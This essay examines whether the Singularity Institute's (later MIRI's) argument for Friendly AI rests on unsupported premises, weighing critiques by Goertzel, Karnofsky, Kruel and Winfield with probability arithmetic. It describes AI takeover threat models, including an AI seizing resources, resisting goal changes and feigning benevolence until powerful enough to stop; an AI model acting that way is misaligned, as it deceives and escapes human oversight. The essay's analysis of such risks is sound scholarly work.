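# The Charge That the Singularity Institute's Case for Friendly AI Rests on Unsupported Assumptions

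## What did the Singularity Institute argue?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small non-profit in California, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its researchers argued that a machine able to improve its own design would soon far exceed human intelligence, and would destroy humanity unless its builders had made its goals safe beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, coined the term "Friendly AI" for a very capable AI whose goals reliably fit human values. Computer scientists, roboticists and others replied that the institute's argument was a chain of suppositions, like science fiction, with little evidence behind it.

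Judging that charge requires knowing what the institute claimed and how strongly. Both are somewhat unclear, partly because the tidiest statements of its argument come from people who rejected it.

### The institute and its advocates

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to speed up the development of AI. He then began to worry about the risks of AI, and from 2005 the institute worked on them in Silicon Valley. Little had been written on the subject. When Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which came out in 2008, he could find "no existing major works to cite".

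From 2006 to 2012 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had started with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The speakers included sceptics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007 and the economist Robin Hanson in 2009. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to the organisation behind Singularity University. The institute became MIRI the following month.

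Yudkowsky was the main theorist. MIRI billed him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement" in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book version of their late 2008 debate. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and each version is better able to design the next. Luke Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director by 2012. Michael Anissimov, whom the critics also answered, had co-written a 2009 conference paper about moving AI futurism away from "storytelling" and towards probability distributions, so people around the institute knew early on how their case sounded to outsiders. Institute authors usually cited Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) for the claim that advanced AI systems tend to pursue goals and gather resources.

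### Good's argument

The oldest part of the case is a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), which Loosemore wrote with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quotes it. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

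The first steps are hard to fault, but they don't justify the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better machine, that doesn't settle how much better the new one will be, how long the next round will take, or whether the gains will shrink as the easy improvements run out. The passage is also only about ability, so an argument that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe needs further claims about what the machine would do with its intelligence.

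Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, which is roughly what Good meant by "ultraintelligent". An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise to superintelligence that recursive self-improvement is supposed to cause. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to react to.

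### Six premises

In 2010 Goertzel wrote an essay, available from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, about what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety is highly likely to end the human race. The Singularity Institute had helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research at the institute. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, and that anyone who wanted one "has to construct it oneself".

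Goertzel constructed an argument for the institute's position from four premises. The first is that a mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people. The second is that human value is fragile as well as complex, so a roughly human-like value system may not be good enough. The third is that hard takeoffs are fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping them. The fourth is that a hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed well enough from these premises, but he disputed the premises themselves.

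Two years later, Holden Karnofsky gave a six-step version of the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute, which had a budget of $541,080 for 2009. His version starts with "some chance" of AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. It then describes a machine that maximises a utility function and that nobody can stop. A utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the machine acts to get the highest score it can. The final step is the need for a "Friendliness theory".

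Neither version is complete. Karnofsky defines AGI from the start as vastly more intelligent than people, and so steps over the question of how it gets that way, which is the question that Good's argument addresses. Goertzel covers that with his hard takeoff but leaves out the utility function. Put together, they give six premises:

1. People can build machines far more intelligent than themselves, perhaps within 20 to 100 years.
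2. An AI that can improve itself will do so fast.
3. It will act to maximise a fixed goal.
4. People could not stop it.
5. Nearly all goals are disastrous for people, unless the designers choose them with great care.
6. Researchers can work out a theory of friendliness in advance, before such a machine exists.

The danger, as the institute described it, needs premises 1 to 5 together. Without the first there is no such machine. If the second fails, people have time to watch the thing develop and correct it. If the third fails, nothing pushes the machine to remake the world in the service of one aim, and if the fourth fails, somebody switches it off. If the fifth fails, most such machines would be tolerable to live with. Karnofsky called the scenario "conjunctive" for this sort of reason: the conclusion needs several claims all to be true. (Whether the institute ever showed that they were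 likely to be true together is a dispute of its own.)

The institute's warning does not depend on premise 6. If the premise were false, the danger could still be real, and humanity would be in more trouble. But the institute also needed premise 6 to justify asking for money and talent to develop a theory of friendliness. A critic who attacks only this premise therefore challenges the institute's programme but not its warning. Karnofsky did this with his first objection. He imagined an AGI whose proof of Friendliness had been checked by a hundred of the world's best-qualified people, and he still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched it on. MIRI moved some way towards this position after 2023, when it turned to campaigning for an international halt.

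### The summaries against the institute's own texts

Karnofsky and Goertzel were both writing to disagree, so their summaries need checking. It is some reassurance that Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's post in draft and that the comment Karnofsky printed from him contains no complaint about its six steps, but the institute's own texts are better evidence. The most useful are a short 2010 statement of the institute's position, Yudkowsky's chapter, and a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the institute, which people had recommended to Karnofsky as the clearest current explanation of the basics.

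The texts are, if anything, more modest about premise 1 than the summaries are. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) admit that nobody knows how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, and that "we can't have much confidence" that one will arrive within a few decades. They ask only that people allow for the possibility. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, say that broadly human-level AI "may" come this century. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in a chapter with the same title, claim there is a substantial chance of it before 2100.

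Yudkowsky and colleagues also argue for premise 2. They say that each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, but that the easiest improvements come first, so returns may diminish. They expect the first effect to outweigh the second for two reasons. By the time anyone writes the right software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. Human intelligence is also not a ceiling, since humans are only the first species intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. They conclude that an AI with human-like research ability "might" reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures, which is a hedged claim that a hard takeoff will occur. Muehlhauser and Salamon see "a good chance" of one, given human-level AI.

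Premise 3 fits the texts more loosely. In his chapter Yudkowsky works with a broader notion than the utility function, which he calls an "optimization process": a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". His illustration is a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, yet he can predict where they will end up. A superintelligence would be like the driver, with the future as the city. The 2010 statement comes closer to the premise as Karnofsky gave it, for there Yudkowsky and colleagues write that "many AIs will converge toward a tendency to maximize some goal", and cite Omohundro for it. (Many, not all.)

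The institute uses an analogy to explain why it expects an AI's goal to stay fixed. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would judge the pill by the values he has now. An AI considering a change to its own goals would likewise judge the change by its present goals, and would usually find that the change served them badly. This is a reason to fear a machine with bad goals, because it would keep them, but it is also the institute's main reason to hope that a Friendly machine would stay Friendly while rewriting itself.

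Support for premise 4 comes mostly from Yudkowsky's chapter. He argues that when people hear "intelligence", they think of Einstein compared with an ordinary person, when they should think of humans compared with mice. On that scale, the range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. He answers the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that intelligence produced guns. He then supposes that the AI gets molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could then rearrange the solar system unopposed. The comparison with mice is a fair reason to think that a large enough gap in intelligence would be decisive, but it doesn't establish how large the gap must be, and the nanotechnology is a further supposition.

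On premise 5, the critics' wording differs from the institute's. Goertzel's first ingredient is the claim that a mind drawn at random will probably be unfriendly. Yudkowsky says that the space of possible minds is so large that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He concludes that nobody may guess an AI's motives from human nature, in either direction. He uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for jumping from what a superintelligence could do to what it will do, and his first example is the inference that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would.

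So premise 5 depends on an argument about resources as well as on the width of mind space. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that human survival depends on scarce things, and that an AI may have other uses for them. It might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose that has nothing to do with people, who would die as a result. Yudkowsky later illustrated this with a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In a list of claims that Caplan (2016) reproduced, he wrote that it "doesn't hate you", but that people consist of atoms it could use for paperclips. On this reading, nearly all goals are disastrous because they leave people out, and a machine powerful enough to pursue any of them to the limit would take what people need to live. The care in premise 5 is needed because, on the institute's account, human values are extremely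 complicated and mostly not visible to the people who hold them, so designers who write down a short list of what matters will miss something.

Premise 6 was the institute's oldest theme. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky set out to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. By 2010, he and his colleagues had made this aim more specific. They conceded that nobody can guarantee the outcome of an AI's dealings with the world, but thought it might be possible to guarantee what the AI is trying to do. For example, someone inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't tell that it would beat Kasparov, but might well find that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Yudkowsky was still far from sure that the work would succeed. He thought it more likely that the problem is solvable and "no one will get around to solving it in time" than that humans are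 incapable of solving it.

The six premises are therefore a fair account of the institute's argument, except that Goertzel's version has "highly likely" where the institute's texts often use "may", "might" and "could". He didn't invent the stronger claim, though. He wrote his essay because commenters on his blog kept telling him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was as good as killing everyone, and he attributed the Scary Idea to some of the institute's researchers and the community around them. Much of the later argument went wrong because critics attacked the claim that doom is likely, while advocates could answer by citing texts that said it is possible.

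### How this differs from Kurzweil's forecast

Critics often mistook the institute's argument for a version of Kurzweil's. This was understandable because the institute had "Singularity" in its name, Kurzweil had helped to start its Summit, and the first lines of the 2010 statement give "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion and cite Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, among other sources.

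Kurzweil's argument is a forecast about technology in general. He extrapolates the exponential growth of computing power and other technologies to predict when machines will match and then surpass people. The institute's argument doesn't depend on such extrapolation. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI is mainly a software problem that needs new insight, not a hardware problem "that will fall to Moore's Law" (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). Hardware plays nearly the opposite role in their case, because the longer the insight takes, the more idle computing power there will be when it arrives, and the more sudden the jump in AI's abilities.

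The two also differ over what to do. Karnofsky, who had watched Kurzweil speak at the Summits, got the impression that Kurzweil thinks safety depends on transparency and strong institutions and sees no special need for Friendliness theory. Goertzel listed Kurzweil, Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the people who were closely familiar with the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea.

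This affects how much weight each objection deserves. If Moore's law is running out, that is a serious objection to Kurzweil's argument. It is a weaker objection to the institute's argument, because it bears only on the date in premise 1 and the hardware glut behind premise 2, not on premises 3 to 6.

### False, unsupported, or too vague

"Unsupported assumptions" can mean several things, and critics of the institute often slid between them.

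Sometimes the critic thinks a premise is false. Goertzel doubted that human value is particularly fragile. He thought it fairly robust, since it has changed a great deal over history and already takes many forms. This denies part of premise 5, and it is an empirical claim that needs evidence as much as the institute's does.

More often the complaint is that nobody has given good reason to believe the premise, even if it is true. Goertzel, for example, thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. Karnofsky made the same complaint about premise 3. People had referred him to Omohundro's paper for the argument that an AGI will have goals, but he found that it begins by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. "The premise I'm disputing", Karnofsky wrote, "seems embedded in its very definition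 of AI." Citing the paper can't support premise 3, because the paper assumes it, but that doesn't show that premise 3 is wrong.

Another charge is that a premise is too vague to test. Karnofsky thought the institute's arguments so vague that a tight rebuttal was impossible, since he couldn't tell which of several possible replies it would choose to defend. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which items on a list of claims he denied, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first item "sufficiently jargony" that he couldn't say whether he agreed. The institute's own wording of premise 2 is also vague. "Faster than people can develop safety measures" doesn't specify a length of time, and depends as much on how quickly people work as on the machine. The problem is worse for premise 5. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe AI might imitate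 benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. That could well be true, but it means that good behaviour in early systems would be little evidence against the premise, so an advocate should explain what would be.

Muehlhauser conceded to Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct or, where incorrect, "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

The charge that the arguments are vague is hard to combine with the charge that they are false, since a premise has to be definite before it can be wrong. Karnofsky came close to making both. He called the arguments too vague to rebut, but he also gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He didn't claim to have a tight case for that number, but it is still a forecast, and later events can be evidence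 against it, as they can against the institute's forecasts.

Evidence for or against a premise that had no support in 2010 may have appeared since, in which case the old complaint no longer settles whether to accept it. The complaint that a premise is vague still applies until somebody states the premise more exactly.

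## Did the institute show that its scenario was likely, and did it need to?

Goertzel was still an adviser to the institute when he attacked the Scary Idea in October 2010. In his essay on the IEET site, he explained that despite his former title, the only research he had directed there was OpenCog, and that he gave up the title after the institute decided OpenCog fell outside its focus. He enjoyed the Summits and did not object to the institute's existence or to most of its activities.

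In the blog comments that provoked him, several people said they hoped OpenCog would fail. One of them, probably with no direct link to the institute, told him that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being 100% sure of its safety was "committing the Holocaust". Others sent him similar messages privately.

Goertzel reasoned that someone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not build AGI or publish theory about how to build it. Such a person should look for a design that somebody can prove safe in advance, and do nothing practical until one is found. That is a lot to ask of a research field, and Goertzel had found no "clear logical argument" to back it. He agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, and he thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task). But pointing out that something scary is possible, he wrote,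 is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

The distinction is sound, and it affects who has to prove what. A plausible story is enough to justify telling a chemist that her experiment might go wrong and that she should take care. But if I tell her that it will very probably kill everyone and that she must stop, I have to give her evidence that this outcome is very probable.

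### Kruel's request for numbers

Alexander Kruel, a German reader of LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote, soon used Goertzel's distinction as the motto of a post. Kruel said he donated to the institute, but he wanted to know how it had reached its conclusions. Earlier that year, Kruel (2010) had called its case "a castle in the air" in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI is the institute's acronym). He saw a framework of mutually supporting estimates that he couldn't tell apart from well-constructed fiction.

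Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Kruel had mistaken a conclusion for a premise. He called the intelligence explosion "the conclusion of a lot of other disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning that any one of them would be enough to support it. He told Kruel to read the debate with Hanson and several other long texts, and left it to other readers to find the links. When Kruel asked for data, Yudkowsky asked whether he had better data from somewhere else, and added that suspending judgment "is not a realistic policy".

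Kruel was not satisfied and wrote, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" He said that if somebody claimed that running a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would want to know where the 75% came from, and would not accept "do you have better data than me?" as an answer. He was right about that, since lacking a good estimate is no reason to adopt someone else's. But Yudkowsky had a point too, because a person deciding where to give money acts on some estimate even if he gives it to another charity.

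In November, Kruel (2010) used *What I would like the SIAI to publish* to ask the institute, or anyone convinced of the Scary Idea, to set out "concisely and mathematically" the decision procedure that had made friendly AI their top priority, with their probabilities and the reasoning behind them. He wanted them to compare AI with other existential risks (risks that could end humanity), count the possible harm from slowing AI research, and weigh gradual development against an intelligence explosion. They should also explain whether a superhuman AI would be dangerous without something like advanced nanotechnology to use, and account for the disagreement of most scientists working on AI. As examples to follow, he offered Hanson's estimate for the argument that we live in a computer simulation and the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's discussion of whether deflecting asteroids is worth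 the money.

One commenter thought the request was impossible to meet. He said that people could break the question into pieces and guess at each one, but that their guesses would come from intuition and be accurate to an order of magnitude at best. There would be no data "until after the danger of AGI has destroyed us, or passed". He suspected that the institute gave no numbers because they would only give its opponents something to attack. Kruel replied that he wanted a formula into which people could put their own guesses and see what followed, not figures that would survive peer review.

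This seems a modest thing to want. A formula with blanks creates no knowledge, but it lets two people who disagree about the total see which blanks they would fill in differently. A formula would also have made the institute's argument easier to attack, which is a reason to want one.

Another reader replied to Goertzel that nobody need claim that an AGI without a proof is almost certain to destroy humanity. It's enough that it could, he said, because good engineers assume the worst and design for it. But engineers also consider how likely the worst case is when they decide how much to spend on it. They don't design office blocks to withstand meteorites, because a strike is so unlikely. So the appeal to engineering practice still requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

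In the comments, Goertzel predicted that a formal version of the argument would support hardly any conclusion with confidence, because the uncertainty about each premise was so wide. He expected it to support neither the Scary Idea, that an AGI built without a proof of friendliness would almost certainly be a disaster, nor the claim that it almost certainly wouldn't be.

One participant believed that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI came by then, near 20%. Together, these figures imply about a 10% chance that AI arrives by 2100 and leads to such a catastrophe. If this hearsay is right, Goertzel was accurate when he counted Bostrom among those who rejected the Scary Idea, because 20% is not "highly likely". But he was also a little misleading, because 20% is still a much greater risk of disaster than most people would accept.

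### The arithmetic of a chain

In 2012, Karnofsky again questioned whether the institute's scenario was likely. In his third objection, he wrote that the scenario is "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance" and that he thought it highly unlikely.

He mostly had in mind a sudden jump. Computers were already far better than people in some ways, and the number of those ways was growing. He thought the institute's theory would matter only if a machine better than people in every way arrived before this steady growth had changed the world beyond recognition. If specialised tools came first, they might make people so much better at preparing for AGI that any earlier theory would be useless. He had once compared some of the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

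He also doubted that programmers could build intelligence and then find friendliness missing. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, judged its intelligence only by whether it answered as a well-informed person would. He considered Apple's assistant Siri intelligent to the extent that it was helpful. If AGI were developed in a similar way, its makers might build in much of what the institute called friendliness without noticing.

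These conditions concern whether the institute's work was useful more than whether the danger was real. Karnofsky had other doubts, about when AGI would come, how powerful it would be, and whether it would attack people when it could bargain with them. But he wrote that if those had been his only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong and its scenario likely enough to warrant investment. So even the institute's best-known critic of 2012 did not require it to show that disaster was more likely than not.

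The point about conjunctions holds regardless of his examples. The chance that several claims are all true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. The danger the institute describes requires premises 1 to 5 to all be true. If someone finds each premise very plausible and gives it a 90% chance, given those before it, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%, and at 50% each, about 3%.

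A person can therefore believe each step of the story and still think the whole story more likely false than true. Readers of a well-told scenario can easily miss this, because each step sounds reasonable. But the figures also make the subject hard to dismiss. A sceptic who gives every premise a 50% chance still ends up with a 3% chance of human extinction, and nobody would license a power station that carried that much risk.

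The words "given those before it" matter because the premises are connected. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that an AI would improve itself fast (premise 2) and a 50% chance overall that people could not stop it (premise 4). Multiplying the two gives 25%. But an AI that has improved itself fast is much harder to stop than one that hasn't. If the chance of failing to stop such an AI is 90%, the correct product is 45%.

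In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel (2012) tried at length to spell out the chain of premises. He listed five for an intelligence explosion and four more for the institute being a good use of a donor's money. He called the case "strongly conjunctive" but did not assign probabilities to the premises.

His list contains fewer independent premises than it appears to. The first three are that fast self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so the chance that all three hold is the chance of the third. Someone who gave each 80% and multiplied would get 51%, when the right answer is 80%.

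Kruel is more persuasive about where to donate. If unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping us out and some other danger has a 10% chance, AI looks six times as important. But if researchers are more than six times as likely to solve the other problem, a donation does more good there. So even a proof that AI was the more likely catastrophe would not have shown that the institute deserved donations.

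### Several routes to the same disaster

The number of steps in a chain depends partly on how the writer divides it. Ten steps at 90% each have a combined probability of 35%, though they may describe the same scenario as the five did.

The institute replied by counting routes to disaster instead. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of disaster. Each added route raises the total, and ten such routes would bring it to 65%. Yudkowsky appeals to this kind of calculation with his "disjunctive lines of reasoning".

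Muehlhauser gave a fuller version. After conceding the point about unclear writing, he had said he was working on the problem, and Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. By September 2012 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both posted replies.

Muehlhauser argued that the case for worrying about AI didn't depend on a hard takeoff, though he could see why people thought it did, given the institute's name and the time Yudkowsky had spent arguing for one. In Muehlhauser's version, machines will eventually do most tasks, and they won't necessarily do what people would like. Research could improve the odds that they will, and people should start it now because it may take a long time. The change might be sudden because of an intelligence explosion, or because billions of copies of one AI could fill the idle hardware that the 2010 statement had described. But the first two claims don't depend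 on a sudden change.

Listing more routes to disaster can't raise its probability above the chance that the conditions they share all hold. Machines might overtake people by rewriting themselves or by sheer numbers, but either way somebody must first build machines that capable, the machines' aims must conflict with human welfare, and people must fail to correct them. If the chance that all three conditions hold is, for example, 15%, the total probability can't exceed 15%.

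So the argument remains a chain, but with alternatives at some of the links. There are several ways to arrive at very capable machines, which helps premise 1, and several ways for them to pull ahead quickly, which helps premise 2. Premise 5 gets no such help, since every version needs it in some form. (Karnofsky's objection about tool AI is an attack on premise 3, and it too would apply to most of the routes.)

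Goertzel was "a lot more worried" about nasty people using early AGI systems for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. Such a disaster requires neither premise 2 nor premise 3, and it adds to the total risk from AI. But it does little to justify the institute's programme, because a theory of friendliness won't stop someone who wants an unfriendly machine.

The danger is more probable if it doesn't require a hard takeoff, but it then gives less reason to finish a theory in advance. If machines take over work slowly, people will see early failures and can learn from them, as Goertzel and Karnofsky wanted to do.

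Muehlhauser also answered the Facebook comparison. He thought Karnofsky had misunderstood what the institute wanted to fund. It wanted a team of specialists who would judge, among other things, which lines of research were likely to stay relevant as AI developed, rather than a single theory fixed decades ahead. Such a plan depends on fewer things all going right, but it is also less definite, and a donor in 2012 would have had trouble saying what would count as failure.

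He conceded more about clarity than he had before, agreeing that the institute's arguments were often vague. He blamed a shortage of money and of people who could write the arguments up. The broad argument about machines taking over most tasks came from the outline of a paper that he and three others hadn't found the resources to write. Twelve years after its founding, the institute had made a reasonable case that its scenario was possible and worth studying. It had not shown that the scenario was likely, and its director said that much of the argument was not yet written down.

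### Winfield and faster-than-light travel

In August 2014 the British newspaper *The Observer* ran an article by Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol. *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield 2014) accused people who worried about superintelligence of the fallacy of privileging a hypothesis, which means picking one possibility out of many and giving it close attention before any evidence has set it apart. A doctor does this if she hears a cough and starts by asking whether she can rule out a rare tropical fever. She can't, but the same is true of a hundred other rare diseases.

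Winfield asked his readers to imagine being told that faster-than-light travel might arrive within 100 years, and then hearing about all the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. By the end, he said, they would want to stop all research into it and would have forgotten about climate change.

Winfield supported safety work. He agreed with Bostrom that hardly anyone was working on how to control a superintelligent AI, and counted himself among the few who were. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes an example of the kind of work he had in mind. His team built a small robot that simulates the consequences of its own moves and those of other robots. They set it to cross an arena with a virtual hole in it while a second robot, standing in for a human, headed straight for the hole. The first robot intercepted the second every time.

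Then the team added another stand-in for a human, so that the robot had two to save. In 33 runs it saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The robot clearly had time to save one, but the team had to study the videos to see that it kept switching its choice of which to save. Winfield preferred problems like this, which somebody can observe and then fix, and he thought people should be worrying about "present day AI rather than future superintelligent AI".

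Winfield argued that the danger from superintelligence depended on "a sequence of big ifs". People would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would have to fully understand how it worked, and then succeed in making itself superintelligent. It would have to start consuming resources, accidentally or maliciously, and people would have to fail to shut it down. He judged the risk "improbable", though not impossible.

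He gave no probabilities either, and if each of the five ifs had an 80% chance, the chance of the danger would be about one in three. His notes show that he thought some of the ifs were much weaker than that. The second would take more than an AI as capable as most humans. The AI would need to know everything its design team knew and then have insights the team had missed, which he called "surely very unlikely". Muehlhauser's point about idle hardware is one reply, since a company with one AI as capable as most humans could run thousands of copies as its next design team.

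The comparison with faster-than-light travel is the part of the article that later events can test. Winfield thought the AI of 2014 was as far from general AI as current spaceflight was from practical faster-than-light flight. He said the gap might be even wider, because physicists had candidate designs for a faster-than-light drive consistent with general relativity, while nobody had a theory of general intelligence.

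This was a poor comparison even at the time. Every human being shows that matter can produce general intelligence, but nobody has ever seen anything travel faster than light. The lack of a theory is also less of an obstacle than Winfield supposed, since people built steam engines before they had a proper theory of heat.

The comparison with faster-than-light travel has also aged badly, because AI has advanced since 2014 and faster-than-light travel hasn't. Winfield complained that chess programs, search engines and Siri were each good at "just one thing". A single large language model can now translate, write and correct programs, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about law and medicine. Developers built such models without the theory of general intelligence that Winfield had stressed was missing.

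None of this proves premise 1. Winfield's idea of a general AI was demanding: it would learn, probably over some years, and generalise as a toddler does with wooden blocks. It would understand meaning and, in all likelihood, be aware of itself. Language models learn mostly from huge collections of text before anyone uses them, and people still dispute whether they understand anything. A system that does many kinds of intellectual work may still not do all of them, and premise 1 asks for a machine far more intelligent than people. But AGI no longer belongs in the same class as faster-than-light travel, if it ever did. (Another of Winfield's posts has the title *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029*, so readers can soon check that one as well.)

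The institute deserves only modest credit here. It was right not to rule out human-level AI, but it claimed little more than that in its 2010 statement.

Stronger evidence for premise 1 makes the whole chain more likely but doesn't settle it. Someone who in 2014 gave premise 1 a 50% chance and each of the other four 80% would have given the whole chain 20%. If that person now gives premise 1 95% and changes nothing else, the total rises to 39%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about what such machines would do and whether people could stop them.

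### Whether a tiny chance is enough

Some of the institute's supporters had a fallback position that would make all these estimates unnecessary. They often told Karnofsky that even if the institute's arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was so important that it would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success".

About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of all of them being killed by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If the institute's whole 2009 budget of $541,080 achieved that, each life would have cost about $68, which is very cheap. If the budget cut the chance by only one in a billion, it would have saved 8 lives at about $68,000 each, and a good health charity would have been the better choice. The two results differ only in the assumed cut in risk. A donor in 2012 had no way to measure whether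 a year's work by a small institute would improve humanity's chances by one in a million or one in a billion.

Some advocates raise the stakes by counting people not yet born. One of Bostrom's cautious figures is 10^16 future lives. At that scale, a one-in-a-billion chance is worth 10 million lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth 10,000. Almost any probability above zero is then enough to win the argument, which ought to make people suspicious of the method.

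Karnofsky rejected the fallback as a form of Pascal's mugging, an argument for acting on a tiny, unmeasurable probability because the stakes are vast. In the thought experiment behind the name, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe him, but he can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your disbelief, so you would hand over the wallet if you went by expected value alone.

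The sums also tend to include one remote possibility and leave out others just as remote, such as the institute making matters worse. Kruel pointed out that it could solve problems that also stand in the way of building AGI, and that it might not be able to keep its findings from spies. Karnofsky thought that if the institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk. If a donation has one chance in a million of saving humanity and one chance in a million of dooming it, the expected gain of 8,000 lives is canceled by an equal expected loss.

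Two commenters under *What I would like the SIAI to publish* had already run into this problem in 2010. One defended the comparison with the Holocaust by arguing that a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive is morally the same as killing 6.5 million people for certain. The other replied that if the same AI also had a 0.2% chance of saving all of humanity, the guilty person would be whoever refused to switch it on. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they used different percentages that they had made up.

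Karnofsky reports that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, who led the institute in 2010, agreed that "if there's even a chance" is not a valid argument. Muehlhauser said the institute argued instead for a probability that wasn't tiny. This was the right position, but it brought back the burden Goertzel had described. Anyone who claims the probability isn't tiny has to say roughly what it is and why, which is what Kruel had asked for.

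To justify a small research team, the institute didn't need to show that its scenario was likely. A well-argued estimate of a few per cent would have been enough, because things with a 1% chance happen all the time and people routinely insure against them. Pascal's mugging concerns much smaller chances, like one in a billion, which nobody can tell from one in a trillion. Goertzel's commenters needed a stronger case for their demand that nobody build AGI without a proof of its safety, because obeying it could mean giving up a great deal.

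People die every day, and Goertzel thought advanced AGI would "surely" help to cure diseases and extend life. So he answered the talk of the Holocaust by saying that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma". He was half joking, but he thought AGI might be humanity's best hope of surviving the century, since it could also protect people from other dangerous technologies.

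About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths, the same expected number as a 0.075% chance of killing all 8 billion people. On these rough figures, the delay is worthwhile if people use the year to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent and expects a year of safety work to do some good should therefore accept the delay, but someone who puts it at one in a million should not.

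Goertzel's side of the comparison also depends on a chain of steps. Somebody has to build the AGI, it has to turn out benign and good at medicine, and the cures have to reach his grandmother in time. He gave no more evidence for these steps than the institute gave for its own, and he used "surely" even though he had objected to that sort of word from others.

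## Is it an objection that the scenario sounds like science fiction?

When Kruel compared the institute's case to well-constructed fiction in 2010, he was asking for a better argument. Other people made the comparison to dismiss the subject.

The writer Erik Sofge called the singularity "the rapture for nerds" in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, which seems to date from 2014. His main example was Vernor Vinge, who predicted in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge was a computer scientist at San Diego State University and an acclaimed science fiction writer, and Sofge stressed the fiction writing. Vinge cited a short story by Greg Bear to illustrate how the change might take only hours, which Sofge compared to a prophet quoting scripture.

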